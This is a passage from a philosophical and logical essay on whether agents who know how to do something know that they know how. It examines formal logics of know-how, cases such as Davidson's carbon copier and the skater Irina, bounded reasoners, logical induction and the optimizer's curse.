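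This reply deals with Mr Magoo, but it does not show that indistinguishability is transitive. Williamson's later paper *The KK Principle and Rotational Symmetry* ("KK" is philosophers' name for positive introspection) gives an argument that does not need an observer who reflects on the limits of his eyesight. Someone looks from a distance at an unmarked clock face with a single hand. She can rule out some positions, but she cannot detect a very small rotation. If indistinguishability were transitive, a chain of small rotations would make every position indistinguishable from the actual one, including those she has ruled out. Williamson proves that positive introspection fails in a wide class of such models, including ones in which the observer is unsure how good her eyesight is. The observers in these models are logically omniscient, so their failures of self-knowledge do not come from weak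 reasoning.

For machines, the result can depend on how the modeller describes the instrument. Moses and Shamo treat two situations as indistinguishable to a system when its local state is the same in both, which makes indistinguishability transitive. Suppose the truck's radar reads 55 and may be off by up to 2 mph. The car's speed could then be anything from 53 to 57, and accelerating is safe throughout that range. Because the truck has the same reading in all these situations, it has know-how whenever the radar reads 55, and it knows that it does. The earlier calculation gave the opposite answer because it centred the range on the car's true speed and left the reading out of the state.

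Williamson discusses a related defence of positive introspection by Daniel Greco and Robert Stalnaker, who understand knowledge as information that a knower's state carries under suitable conditions. He objects that being in a state is different from being able to read it. A person's body carries exact information about their blood pressure, but they still have to measure it. This objection has little force against a controller whose stored reading directly determines what it does, but more against a system in which one part has to work out what another part has registered.

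Transitivity supports only the positive result. An agent that lacks know-how is guaranteed to know that it lacks it only if indistinguishability is also symmetric, so that whenever one state is indistinguishable from a second, the second is indistinguishable from the first. Sierra Miranda and Studer find the same difference for knowledge in general. In their models, agents may or may not be informed of one another's strategies, and the relation between states is transitive but not always symmetric. Positive introspection holds in all of these models, but negative introspection fails in some. An agent that has not learned another's plan may be unable to rule out a state in which it has, and so may not know that it doesn't know the plan.

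### An ability that rests on a mistake

Tao and Zhang note that cognitive ability, which requires an action to work only in the states the agent considers, has no truth axiom, meaning that Aφ does not imply φ. They attribute this to the limits of an agent's cognition. But the implication would fail even for an agent that never made a mistake, since a driver who is able to stop may choose not to. The more important principle is what Naumov and Tao call *strategic truth*, Hφ → Sφ, which says that an agent with know-how also has objective ability. The example of the hasty car that mistook a pedestrian for a plastic bag shows that the corresponding principle fails for cognitive ability.

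This car still has genuine knowledge of its ability, because driving on would work in every state it considers. An engineer could learn from that knowledge how the car has classified the object, but not whether the road is safe.

Tao and Zhang could rule out such cases by requiring every agent to consider the state it is actually in, but this would remove the difference between cognitive ability and know-how. The two differ only because an agent may leave its actual state out of consideration. For any two states α and α′ that the agent cannot tell apart, the requirement means that it considers α′ when it is in α′. By condition (b), it then also considers α′ when it is in α. It therefore considers every state it cannot rule out, which is the definition of know-how.

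Condition (b) is necessary because without it an agent can have an ability and not know it. An example is a car whose label is always right, so that it considers only the pedestrian state when there is a pedestrian and only the bag state when there is a bag, but whose knowledge relation still links the two. When there is a bag, this car has the cognitive ability to keep going without hurting anyone. It does not know that it has this ability, because it would lack it in the pedestrian state, which it cannot rule out. The example is slightly odd, since a car that labels two states differently must differ internally between them. Condition (b) excludes such cases by requiring the agent's knowledge to cover its own cognition.

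The formal definition also differs from the way Tao and Zhang use it. They read Aχ, where χ is "hitting an obstacle", as the ability to foresee that the car's *current* action leads to a collision, and they argue that a car with this ability knows that it has it and should warn the driver. But the formal clause requires only that *some* action would lead to a collision in the states the car considers. A car travelling safely beside a wall meets this condition because it could steer into the wall, so a warning system built on the formal clause would keep sounding even though the car's current action is safe.

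### Actions that never occur

The clause for ability also has an unintended consequence. It requires φ to be true at *every* play in which the agent performs the action from a state it considers, so it is automatically met if there are no such plays.

Tao and Zhang's definition of a game allows any set of plays. A game could therefore have one agent, a car, and one initial state, which the car considers. Its two actions are braking and swerving, but in the only play it brakes and stops. Because no play includes swerving, it is vacuously true that swerving brings about any outcome. The car then has the cognitive ability to crash, to avoid crashing and even to bring about a contradiction. An agent that considers no state, such as a doorbell whose sensor has failed, has every ability for the same reason.

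The Ability axiom, ¬A⊥, is therefore false in the braking game. To prove the axiom in Lemma 4.3, Tao and Zhang suppose that some action *d* brings about a contradiction. They then take any play in which the agent performs *d* from a state it considers, and point out that no contradiction is true there. This step relies on the unstated assumption that such a play exists.

Adding a condition to the definition of a game repairs the lemma. Whenever a play starts in an initial state α, then for every agent and every action *d*, there must be a play that starts in a state the agent considers from α and in which the agent performs *d*. The axiom requires exactly this, since A⊥ is true wherever the condition fails. The condition excludes the failed doorbell, because every agent must now consider at least one state wherever a play starts. Tao and Zhang's definition of a game allows such failures,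 but when they introduce the axiom they say they are setting aside agents that have lost their cognitive ability, so the added condition matches their intention.

The large game in the completeness proof already meets the new condition, but the proof has a separate gap. A⊤, where ⊤ is a statement that is always true, holds in every game because there is always at least one action and ⊤ is true whatever the agent does. Yet it does not follow from the six axioms. If we treat every statement of the form Aφ as false, the axioms remain true and the rules of inference still preserve truth, but A⊤ is false, so it cannot be derived. The six axioms are therefore incomplete, and adding A⊤ as a seventh closes the gap.

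Neither problem affects Knowledge of Ability, because its proof does not require a play to exist. An agent with an empty ability of this kind has that ability in every state it cannot rule out, so it knows that it has the ability.

Other logicians handle impossible actions differently. Naumov and Tao assumed in their earlier system that a game never halts, so every combination of votes leads to a next state and no coalition can bring about a contradiction. In *Knowing-How under Uncertainty* they dropped this assumption to allow for systems that shut down, and accepted that H<sup>c</sup>⊥ is sometimes true. Wang's definition of know-how requires a plan to be "strongly executable", meaning the agent can perform each step wherever the earlier steps may have led.

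The following table sets out what each assumption contributes.

| Assumption | What it secures | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| "Able" means know-how: one action works in every state the agent cannot rule out | ability does not vary within a group of indistinguishable states | agent *a* in T<sub>5</sub> has objective ability and does not know it |
| Indistinguishability is transitive | an agent with know-how knows that it has it | the agent in state 4 has know-how and does not know it |
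| Indistinguishability is also symmetric | an agent without know-how knows that it lacks it | someone who is wrong about a safe's combination thinks they can open it |
| Knowledge is logically closed | the agent knows every consequence of what it knows | an agent has all the information it needs and misses the conclusion |
| The agent considers the same states from any two states it cannot tell apart (condition (b)) | an agent with cognitive ability knows that it has it | the car whose labels are always right does not know that it can safely keep going |
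| The agent considers its actual state | cognitive ability implies objective ability | the hasty car "knows its ability" and hurts the pedestrian |
| Every action occurs in some play from a state the agent considers | no agent can bring about a contradiction | swerving, which never occurs, counts as achieving everything |

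## People who can do something without knowing that they can

Philosophers of action, working without formal logic, have described people who can do something without knowing that they can. Most of these cases come from two disputes, one over whether people always know what they are intentionally doing and the other over whether knowing how to do something is a matter of knowing a fact. Each case conflicts with an assumption behind the proof.

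### Ten carbon copies

Before photocopiers, people made duplicates by layering carbon paper between ordinary sheets and writing hard on the top one. The philosopher Donald Davidson imagined trying to make ten legible copies this way. He would not know, or believe with any confidence, that the impression was reaching the bottom sheet. But if it was, he argued, he would certainly be making ten copies intentionally.

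The example became the best-known objection to Elizabeth Anscombe's claim, in *Intention* (1957), that people who act intentionally know what they are doing without observing themselves. She called this *practical knowledge* and described it as "the cause of what it understands". A woman writing on a blackboard can know, with her eyes shut, what she is writing, whereas someone watching her learns it by reading the words. Her knowledge also helps to produce the words. Pavese defends a recent version of the claim in *Knowledge, Action, and Defeasibility*.

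Anscombe's claim is about what people are doing, not what they are able to do. But anyone who knows that they are succeeding at something can conclude that they are able to do it. Davidson's copier cannot draw this conclusion, because he does not know that he is succeeding.

| How far the impression reaches | He writes once and stops | He writes, checks, and repeats for any missing copies |
|---|---|---|
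| All ten copies | ten copies | ten copies |
| Only seven | seven copies | ten copies |

The copier cannot tell which row he is in. If he can write only once, he has objective ability in the top row but lacks know-how, which requires one action that works in every state he cannot rule out. The case therefore counts against the premise that being able means having know-how, but not against the theorem about know-how. It also illustrates the companion result, since the copier knows that he lacks know-how.

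Michael Thompson and Will Small defend Anscombe by distinguishing two versions of the example. *Intentional Action, Know-how, and Lucky Success* (Kirley 2022) sets out their argument. In the normal version, the copier would check the bottom sheet and write again if necessary. He is making ten copies all along, and knows that he is, just as someone can be driving to a friend's house while taking a wrong turn. His plan works in both rows of the table, and Fervari and colleagues allow a strategy to include a test, so he has know-how by their definition. In the other version, the copier gets only one attempt. Thompson and Small agree that he does not know he is making ten copies, but they deny that he makes them intentionally, because they think his success is too lucky, like winning a lottery.

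Their defence weakens the connection between Anscombe's claim and knowledge of ability, because it relies on the fact that "he is making ten copies" can be true of a process that never finishes. Shepherd and Carter (2022) report in *Knowledge, Practical Knowledge, and Intentional Action* that Thompson holds the agent would still have this knowledge even if a hydrogen bomb stopped most of the action from happening. Someone can therefore know in this sense that they are making ten copies without knowing that they can finish them.

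Davidson did think an agent must know what they are doing under some description. The copier, for example, knows that he is pressing hard on a sheet of paper and is unsure only about the result. Hunter (2015), in *Davidson on Practical Knowledge*, argues against the standard reading that Davidson and Anscombe held very similar views.

### Luck, skill and confidence

Kirley rejects the comparison with the lottery because it confuses flukes, which do not come from the agent's skill, with surprising successes, which may. If a player names a number from one to six, rolls a die, and wins unless that number comes up, a win would be unsurprising but still luck. A dancer with stage fright may be surprised to get a difficult move right, even though she does it by skill.

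Kirley's example of a fluke resembles the traveller's choice at the fork. Peter, a chess player short of time, knows that exactly one of two procedures will force checkmate but cannot remember which. He picks one arbitrarily and wins. The copier, by contrast, could make ten copies again in similar conditions. Kirley argues that the copier may therefore know how to make them, in the ordinary sense, without knowing that he knows how.

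People can also be skilled at something and still fail at it often, which the formal definition of know-how does not allow. Shepherd and Carter give the example of the baseball player Albert Pujols, who batted .359 in 2003, when the league average was .263. They argue that he got many of his 212 hits that year intentionally, because they resulted from his control over the swing. But he usually did not know, as he swung, that he was getting a hit, because a belief that is right about one time in three is too unreliable to be knowledge.

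Any swing Pujols could take would fail against some pitch or arrangement of fielders that he cannot rule out. His case, like the copier's, counts against the claim that ability requires know-how. But he can still know how good he is at hitting by looking up his average. So a person can be unable to foresee a particular success without misjudging their general ability.

One way to keep part of Anscombe's claim is to require confidence instead of knowledge. Kirley counts Kieran Setiya among the philosophers who revise the claim in response to the copier. Setiya proposes, roughly, that someone who is doing something intentionally must either believe that they are doing it or be more confident of it than they would otherwise be. They can also meet the condition indirectly, by doing it through other actions that meet it. The copier meets the condition because he is more confident that he is making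 ten copies than he would be if he had never meant to make them.

Setiya's condition is far weaker than the theorem's conclusion, because it doesn't require the person's confidence to be high or to match their real chances of success. Kirley's dancer has performed the move successfully while practicing, but on stage her nerves make her greatly overestimate the risk of a mistake. She may satisfy the condition and still be badly wrong about what she can do.

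### Irina's jump

The second dispute goes back to Gilbert Ryle, who denied that knowing how to do something consists in knowing facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* quotes his 1949 argument that if acting intelligently required first considering a fact intelligently, that considering would require an earlier act of considering, and nobody could begin.

Stanley and Williamson (2001) argue in *Knowing How* that knowing how is a kind of knowledge of facts. On their view, roughly, Hannah knows how to ride a bicycle if there is some way of riding that she knows is a way for her to ride. They answer Ryle by denying that she has to think about this fact before she acts.

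In their analysis, as in the logics, an agent knows how to do something when there is an action that the agent knows would work. If they are right, the step from knowing how to knowing that one knows how is a case of positive introspection. Williamson rejects positive introspection, so he can treat knowing how as knowledge of a fact and still deny that everyone who has it knows that they have it.

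Bengson and Moffett (2007), in *Know-how and concept possession*, describe a figure skater, Irina, who thinks that a jump called the salchow takes off from the front outside edge of the skate. The correct take-off is from the back inside edge. She also has a neurological abnormality that makes her move differently from how she thinks she is moving. Whenever she attempts a salchow in her mistaken way, the abnormality makes her perform the correct one, and she never notices the difference. They conclude that she is able to do a salchow but does not know how.

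Irina has not ruled out that her nervous system is normal, and if it were, the same attempt would produce a different jump. So she has objective ability without know-how, and the premise that fails in the copier's case also fails in hers. But Bengson and Moffett do not say that she is unaware of her ability, and she may well believe that she can do the jump.

It is less clear whether such a belief amounts to knowledge. Kirley adapts an example from Katherine Hawley about Susie, who thinks she can annoy her brother by smoking, when in fact her tapping on the cigarette tin while she smokes annoys him. She is right that she would succeed, but arguably she does not know it, because she is wrong about how. Irina makes a similar mistake. But if a coach repeatedly confirmed that her jumps were salchows, she could come to know that her attempts produce them. She would then have know-how by the formal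 definition, though she would still be wrong about what her feet were doing.

In a survey by Bengson and colleagues, the vast majority of participants agreed with Bengson and Moffett that Irina could do the jump but did not know how. *One More Twist* (2019), which discusses the survey, argues that the story is ambiguous, so the answers may partly reflect how participants filled in the details.

Bengson and Moffett use a second version of the story against Stanley and Williamson. This time Irina's coach has told her the correct sequence, so she knows a way to do a salchow and knows that it is one. But she mistakes the back inside edge of her skate for the front outside edge. She again means to make the wrong movement, and the abnormality again corrects it. She meets Stanley and Williamson's basic condition, but she would teach the jump wrongly, and Bengson and Moffett deny that she knows how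 to do it.

The faulty premise here is that an agent who knows which action works can pick it out when the time comes. Moore relied on this premise when he assumed that anyone who knows that dialling 11L-22R-33L will open a safe can follow that instruction, but someone who confuses left turns with right turns cannot.

Stanley and Williamson reply to cases like this by requiring the person to know the fact under a *practical mode of presentation*, a way of grasping an action that is suited to performing it. A common comparison is with a man who sees in a mirror that somebody's trousers are on fire but doesn't realise that they are his own. He has noticed a fact about himself, but not in a form that would make him reach for water. In the same way, Rusu (2025) points out in *Practical Modes of Presentation* that a footballer may know that kicking the ball in a certain way would score and still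 not know how to score.

Critics doubt that the reply works. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that it cannot explain how someone could know that a certain way of moving is a way to swim without knowing how to swim. Bengson and Moffett find it unclear what a practical mode of presentation is. They think Irina's problem is that she misunderstands the edges, so they also require that a person at least minimally understand the way of acting. They allow that this might be one way to spell out what a practical mode is, though probably not the one Stanley and Williamson intended.

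Bengson and Moffett also describe the opposite case, in which someone knows how to do something but is unable to do it. They think world-class skaters know how to do a quintuple salchow, a jump with five turns in the air, though few if any can do one. This contradicts strategic truth, Naumov and Tao's name for the principle that know-how implies objective ability. But some know-how does require ability, since nobody could know how to add and be unable to add at all.

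### A pianist and a patient

Kirley's most direct challenge to the theorem is the example of Michelle, a pianist who has not practised for a long time. She wonders whether she still knows how to play Beethoven's *Moonlight Sonata*, sits down, and plays it. Kirley argues that Michelle knew how to play it all along without knowing that she did.

The formal definition has different implications depending on what counts as Michelle's information. If it is only what she can tell by thinking, she cannot rule out that she can no longer play the sonata, so she has objective ability without know-how. If it includes everything stored in her nervous system, as it might on Moses and Shamo's account of local states, her state differs from that of a Michelle who can no longer play it. She then has know-how and also "knows" that she has it, even though she has to play the sonata to find out. Neither reading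 matches Kirley's description. The proof uses the same indistinguishability relation for the information that guides an agent's actions and the information behind its judgements about itself, but in Michelle the two differ.

A defender of the principle could limit it to people who are doing the thing at the time. Kirley replies that Michelle might brace for a wrong chord that never comes. A deaf pianist might play just as well and have to wait for a friend to tell her how it went. Knowing that one knows how does matter for some purposes. Kirley thinks a teacher who demonstrates the sonata needs it, because a failed demonstration could leave the student worse off.

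The separation also occurred in Henry M., an amnesic patient who could learn new skills but could not retain new facts (Bzdak, 2008, *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*). In an experiment by the psychologist Brenda Milner, Henry M. practised tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror. He improved over three days, although he did not remember the earlier sessions. Bzdak argues that Stanley and Williamson must therefore be wrong. They could answer that Henry M. retained knowledge of a fact that guided his hand but that he could not put into words. Even if that is right, he would have had little basis for telling anyone beforehand that he could do the task.

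### Other assumptions, and how often the cases arise

Kirley also imagines someone who suspects, without quite believing, that a certain technique will prove a theorem. If the suspicion is right, the technique works in every possible situation, because mathematical facts do not vary. This person then has know-how by the formal definition, as Boris does at the chessboard. A logically omniscient agent would know this but this person does not, so the premise that fails is logical closure.

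In an example from Juan Piñeros Glasscock that Shepherd and Carter discuss, Sisyphus mops a floor with water that slowly gets dirtier, until he is only moving dirt around. Just before that point he is still cleaning the floor intentionally, but he does not know it, because he cannot tell this moment from one slightly later when he no longer is. The example assumes that indistinguishability is not transitive and, like Williamson's argument from margins for error, depends on differences too small to notice.

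One possible counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, so if any of these cases is coherent, ordinary agents can have an ability without knowing it. The cases do not show how often this happens. John Schwenkler, whom Shepherd and Carter quote, considers similar cases of intentional action without knowledge "decidedly unusual". Shepherd and Carter think they are common, and list putting in golf, shaving over a rough patch of skin without drawing blood, and cracking an egg without spilling the yolk. To find out how common unknown abilities are, researchers would have to sample the things people can do and record whether they knew beforehand that they could. Imagined cases cannot serve as that sample, because philosophers choose them for being exceptions.

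## Agents that do not draw every conclusion from what they believe

Kirley's would-be prover suspects that a technique will work but doesn't know it. The prover has all the information needed to know, but hasn't derived the answer. Limited reasoners are often in this position. We can use the example of a lock to see what happens to the theorem about ability when an agent doesn't know everything that follows from what it knows.

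### A lock with a million codes

Suppose a lock has a million possible codes and allows one attempt. The manufacturer publishes a mathematical function and a target value. The lock opens for a code if the function turns that code into the target, and exactly one code does this. The function is *one-way*, which means that anyone can easily compute its value for a given code, but nobody has a practical method of working back from the target to the code. To find the code, an agent has to test candidates one by one on paper. (A real computer would get through a million tests quickly, so the numbers here stand in for much larger ones.)

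The published function and target determine the code. For anyone who has read them, only one state remains possible, and one code opens the lock in that state. Every such reader therefore has know-how by the formal definition, even though these readers could differ a great deal.

| Agent | What it does | Chance of opening the lock | What it has worked out about its chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | dials the code that follows from the publication | 100% | it will succeed |
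| Searching | tests 1,000 codes, then dials the right one if it has found it | 0.1% | its chance is 0.1% |
| Habitual | dials the right code because it always dials that code | 100% | nothing |

All three have objective ability, since nothing prevents any of them from dialling the right code. The searching agent knows it has this ability, because it has read that exactly one code works. It can also calculate its chance of finding the code, which is 1,000 in a million, or 1,001 in a million if it guesses after an unsuccessful search. So an agent that is bad at opening the lock can still judge accurately how likely it is to succeed.

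The habitual agent, by contrast, succeeds every time but has no belief about whether it will. So an agent can succeed reliably on a single fixed task without estimating whether it will succeed.

Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, makes the same complaint about the standard account of knowledge. If someone honestly tells an agent the product of two huge primes, the account implies that the agent "knows" the primes, whether or not it has a computer. Thomason (2016), in *Remarks on the Problem of Logical Omniscience*, points out that the word "can" is equally problematic. An algorithm that picks two smaller primes at random "can" factor the product in one step. Yet people say they can't log into someone else's email account because they don't know the password, although they could type it.

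### Four ways to model a limited reasoner

Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* compares four ways of representing what an agent has actually worked out. Kφ still stands for idealised knowledge, and Xφ stands for explicit knowledge.

- In the *syntactic approach*, the modeller simply lists the sentences that the agent knows in each state, and Xφ is true if φ is on the list.
- With *awareness*, Xφ is true if Kφ is true and φ also belongs to a set of sentences that the agent is aware of.
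- With *algorithmic knowledge*, the agent has a procedure that answers "Yes", "No" or "?" when given a sentence, and Xφ is true if the answer for φ is "Yes".
- With *impossible worlds*, the agent may consider situations that break the laws of logic, and Xφ is true if φ holds in all the situations it considers, including those.

Halpern and Pucella review a proof that each of these approaches can represent an agent that knows exactly the sentences on any given finite list, as long as the modeller doesn't require the agent to consider a logically possible state. Without that requirement, no general law of knowledge holds, including the two introspection principles. Requiring an agent to consider its actual state restores the principle that whatever is known is true, but not introspection. The modeller therefore has to add a condition to guarantee that an agent with know-how explicitly knows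 that it has it.

### Where the step breaks

The original theorem, Hφ → KHφ (with H for know-how), still holds because neither H nor K has changed. However, KHφ can be true when XHφ is false.

In a model with awareness, an agent can know how to achieve φ without knowing that it does. This happens when Hφ, the sentence "I know how to achieve φ", is true in every state the agent cannot rule out but is missing from its awareness set. By definition, preventing this requires that Hφ be in the awareness set wherever it is true. This requirement is far weaker than logical omniscience, since the agent may still miss every other consequence of its information.

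The strictness of the condition depends on what "aware" means. Economists usually assume that an agent is aware of a sentence if it is aware of every basic statement in it. "I know how to open the lock" contains no basic statement beyond "the lock is open", so anyone who understands the goal meets the condition. *Ignorance with(out) Grasping* (Kubyshkina and Petrolo, 2026) develops a related idea, that an agent must grasp the topic of a sentence. It adapts an example about William III of England, who could have had views on avoiding a war with France but none on avoiding a nuclear war. In the paper's system, putting "the agent is ignorant whether" in front of a sentence leaves its topic unchanged. If "the agent knows how to" works the same way, grasping the goal is again enough. Both proposals suit people who lack a concept, whereas the searching agent has all the concepts it needs but is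 short of computing time.

Algorithmic knowledge fits it better. Halpern and Pucella call a procedure *sound* if it answers "Yes" only when the sentence is true in every state the agent considers, and "No" only when the sentence is false in at least one. Suppose a sound procedure receives the sentence Hφ, Hφ is true, and the agent considers exactly the states it cannot rule out. By the theorem, Hφ is true in all of those states, so the procedure cannot answer "No". But it can answer "?", so the agent can have know-how without being able to confirm it. To rule this out, the procedure must also be complete for sentences of this kind, meaning that it answers "Yes" to Hφ whenever Hφ is true.

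At the lock, however, the searching agent can reach a "Yes" with little reasoning. It can reason that exactly one code matches the published target, that this code is the same in every state it cannot rule out, and that one action therefore works in all of them. It has then worked out that it has know-how in the formal sense, but it is no closer to opening the lock. It lacks *explicit know-how*, which means having worked out, for some particular code, that this code opens the lock.

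Suppose the agent's 614th test succeeds. It now has explicit know-how. For the agent to know explicitly that it has this know-how, its procedure must also answer "Yes" when asked whether it has found a code that works. A simple rule is enough: answer "Yes" once a test has succeeded. Applying the rule takes a single look at the record, even though finding the code may take a million tests. The rule is safe if the procedure gives the same answers in states the agent cannot tell apart, as it must if its only inputs are the question and the agent's own local state. In an awareness model, the modeller has to add this uniformity separately, by giving the agent the same awareness set in all such states, and must also put the sentence about explicit know-how into that set.

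The habitual agent keeps no such record. Its procedure can answer "?" to every question about the lock while another part of the agent dials the right code. Halpern and Pucella's definitions don't require any link between the process that answers questions and the process that chooses actions. Wolpert wants a definition of knowledge that requires correct answers. He objects that without this requirement, a rock on the moon could count as knowing whether it is in sunlight, because its temperature depends on whether it is. By Wolpert's standard, the habitual agent doesn't know that its code works.

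The impossible-worlds approach makes its change earlier, in the set of possibilities the model includes. The modeller draws up a table with a million rows, one for each code that might be right. All but one of the rows are logically impossible, but the searching agent cannot tell which, and each failed test lets it cross out one row. No single code works in every remaining row, so the agent lacks know-how. The formal definition did not give this result for Boris, the chess player who had a winning strategy but couldn't find it.

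Halpern and Pucella apply the impossible-worlds approach to the example of Alice, who does not know whether some large number is prime. She considers one world in which it is prime and another in which it isn't. One of these worlds is impossible, and further calculation would eliminate it. They find it reasonable to assume that Alice knows that she doesn't know the answer. This has to be assumed because the modeller decides which sentences are true in an impossible world. An agent's knowledge of its own know-how also depends on the modeller's choices. If sentences about the agent's know-how have the same truth value in every impossible world as in the actual state, an agent with know-how knows that it has it, and an agent without it knows that it lacks it. Otherwise, neither result is guaranteed.

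Thomason, who recommends Halpern and Pucella's survey as the best source on the subject, thinks none of the four approaches is an adequate solution. A good theory would let us estimate how hard it is to reach a conclusion from given evidence, but in these models the modeller has to supply that difficulty as an input, through the awareness set, the procedure or the impossible worlds.

### Beliefs that come in degrees

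The searching agent's most useful belief about itself is a probability, 0.1%. Impossible-worlds models can represent this belief because they let the agent spread its probability evenly over the million rows. Awareness models cannot, because they always give logically equivalent sentences the same probability, as Halpern and Pucella show. A correct statement about the code that follows from the published facts is therefore exactly as probable as those facts.

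Degrees of belief also give a reason for not drawing every conclusion. Suppose an agent believes whatever it considers at least 99% probable. Before testing any of the lock's million codes, it believes of each one that it will not work. If it combined these beliefs, it would conclude that no code will work, which it knows to be false. *On Lockean beliefs that are deductively closed and minimal change* (2025) shows that, in general, beliefs defined by a threshold over *n* equally likely cases are logically closed only if the threshold is above (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 99.9999% for the lock.

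The same arithmetic applies to an agent's beliefs about its own success. If a plan has 100 steps and each independently succeeds 99% of the time, the agent may rightly believe of each step that it will succeed. But the whole plan succeeds only about 37% of the time, so an agent that concluded from these beliefs that the plan would succeed would be badly overconfident.

### What logical induction guarantees

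Ordinary probability theory doesn't allow uncertainty about statements that can be proved or disproved, because if one statement implies another, the second must be at least as probable as the first. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies it, so a perfectly coherent reasoner must be at least as sure of the digit as of the sum.

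Their alternative, set out in full in *Logical Induction* (2016), treats probabilities as prices. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement is true. Every day the reasoner posts its prices, a slow but reliable theorem prover adds to its list of proved statements, and traders buy and sell. The reasoner is a *logical inductor* if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only limited losses. The classical standard is stricter and forbids any *Dutch book*, a set of bets that guarantees the reasoner a loss. Only a logically omniscient reasoner can meet it, because a bookmaker can exploit any logical fact that the reasoner has missed. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can be a logical inductor.

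One of their theorems is a graded version of introspection. Let φ<sub>1</sub>, φ<sub>2</sub>, … be an efficiently computable sequence of statements, one for each day, and let P<sub>n</sub> be the reasoner's probabilities on day *n*. Choose two bounds *a* and *b*, and margins δ<sub>n</sub> that shrink towards zero. Then there are errors ε<sub>n</sub>, also shrinking towards zero, such that on every day *n*:

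- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is between *a* + δ<sub>n</sub> and *b* − δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>("*a* < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < *b*") > 1 − ε<sub>n</sub>;
- if P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) is outside the range from *a* − δ<sub>n</sub> to *b* + δ<sub>n</sub>, then P<sub>n</sub>("*a* < P<sub>n</sub>(φ<sub>n</sub>) < *b*") < ε<sub>n</sub>.

For a series of ever larger locks, let φ<sub>n</sub> be the statement that the code of lock *n* starts with an even digit. If no efficient method predicts these digits and half of them are even, the reasoner's probability for φ<sub>n</sub> settles near 0.5. By the theorem, the reasoner also becomes almost certain that this probability is between 0.4 and 0.6. If it kept underpricing that claim about its own probability, a trader could buy the claim, wait for the theorem prover to confirm it by running the reasoner's program, and collect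 the money. The theorem gives no guarantee when the probability is close to either bound, much as the agent in the row of ten states lost its self-knowledge near the edge.

This is knowledge of one's own beliefs, and an agent may know its beliefs perfectly and still misjudge its abilities. Two further theorems, about whether programs finish, bear more directly on ability. Suppose an agent's problem-solver is a program that stops when it has solved its task, and the tasks come from an efficiently computable sequence. If the solver stops on every task, the probability that a logical inductor assigns on day *n* to the solver stopping on task *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, even if running the solver would take far longer. If the solver stops on none of them, the probability that it stops within any given computable time limit approaches 0. When outcomes follow no pattern that an efficient method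 could find, the probabilities approach the observed frequency, which is about 10% for the statement "the *n*th digit of π is a 7".

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own future reasoning. Roughly, if it learned that it would later give a statement a probability above *p*, it would now give that statement a probability of at least about *p*. The condition in the exact theorem is slightly blurred to avoid self-referential paradoxes. An agent like this could put off a judgement about a hard task, think longer, and expect the later judgement to be worth having.

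All these guarantees hold only in the limit. The errors ε<sub>n</sub> must eventually shrink, but the theorem would still be true of a reasoner that was wrong about itself for the first million days. Garrabrant and colleagues concede that the bounds on how fast their reasoner converges are poor, that it wastes computing resources, and that it does not decide what to think about. The guarantees therefore don't cover an agent with one lock in front of it and time for 1,000 tests.

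### Choosing the action that looks best

An agent with limited time has to estimate how likely its options are to work, and its estimates will contain errors. Even if these errors cancel out on average, choosing the option with the highest estimate can make the agent overconfident. Smith and Winkler (2006) called this effect the optimizer's curse.

Suppose two actions each succeed half the time. The agent estimates each success rate separately, and each estimate is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The average estimate for either action is 0.5, which is correct. The agent then picks the action with the higher estimate.

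| Estimate for one action | Estimate for the other | Estimate for the chosen action |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The four rows are equally likely, so the chosen action has an average estimate of 0.6, but it succeeds only half the time. This error arises because the agent is more likely to choose an action whose estimate happens to be too high, even though nothing is wrong with how it estimates any single action.

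More options make this worse. With ten such actions, the average estimate for the chosen one is almost 0.7. *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an AI textbook's figures for equally good options whose estimation errors follow a bell curve. The average disappointment is about 85% of the errors' standard deviation with three options and about twice the standard deviation with thirty. Auction bidders make a similar mistake. The winner tends to be whoever overestimated the item's value most, and bidders fail to consider that winning would suggest they had overestimated. *Decision System Engineering* (2026) cites a review of classroom auctions in which students bid for a jar worth $8.00 and the winning bid averaged $10.01.

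Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat each estimate as evidence and combine it with prior knowledge by Bayes' rule before choosing. In the example above, an agent that knows both actions succeed half the time will ignore the readings and correctly expect a 0.5 chance of success.

A slightly more complex case shows that the remedy doesn't depend on knowing the answer in advance. Suppose half of all actions have a true success rate of 0.6 and the other half 0.4. A 0.6 action gives a reading of 0.7 three times in four and 0.3 otherwise, while a 0.4 action gives 0.7 one time in four and 0.3 otherwise. The readings are still right on average for each kind of action. After a reading of 0.7, the action is three times as likely to be a 0.6 action as a 0.4 action, so its expected success rate is ¾ × 0.6 + ¼ × 0.4 = 0.55. After a reading of 0.3, it is 0.45. An agent that uses these expected rates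 and chooses whichever of two actions has the higher reading will see at least one 0.7 three times in four, so its average forecast is ¾ × 0.55 + ¼ × 0.45 = 0.525. Its chosen actions do succeed 52.5% of the time, whereas an agent that took the readings at face value would forecast 60%.

Coherent estimates avoid the curse because they already take account of everything the choice depends on. The agent chooses by looking at the readings, and its forecast for each action is the expected success rate *given* those readings. Picking the highest forecast uses no further information, so it adds no error. A raw reading, by contrast, is right on average given the true success rate, which the agent doesn't know when it chooses.

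The correction can also change which action looks best. One reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* imagined ten boxes of gold coins, each marked with an estimate of how many coins it held. One box was marked 50, with no error. The estimates on the other nine had large random errors, and the highest was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins, so the box marked 50 was the best choice.

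Other readers asked where the prior knowledge was supposed to come from. This is a reasonable objection, because Bayesian forecasts match results on average only if the prior matches the actual mix of good and bad actions. Full coherence would also require logical omniscience, which an agent with limited time doesn't have. Such an agent can still keep a record of how often the actions it chose have worked. In the richer case, it would learn from that record that chosen actions with a reading of 0.7 succeed 55% of the time, and it could lower its forecasts to match.

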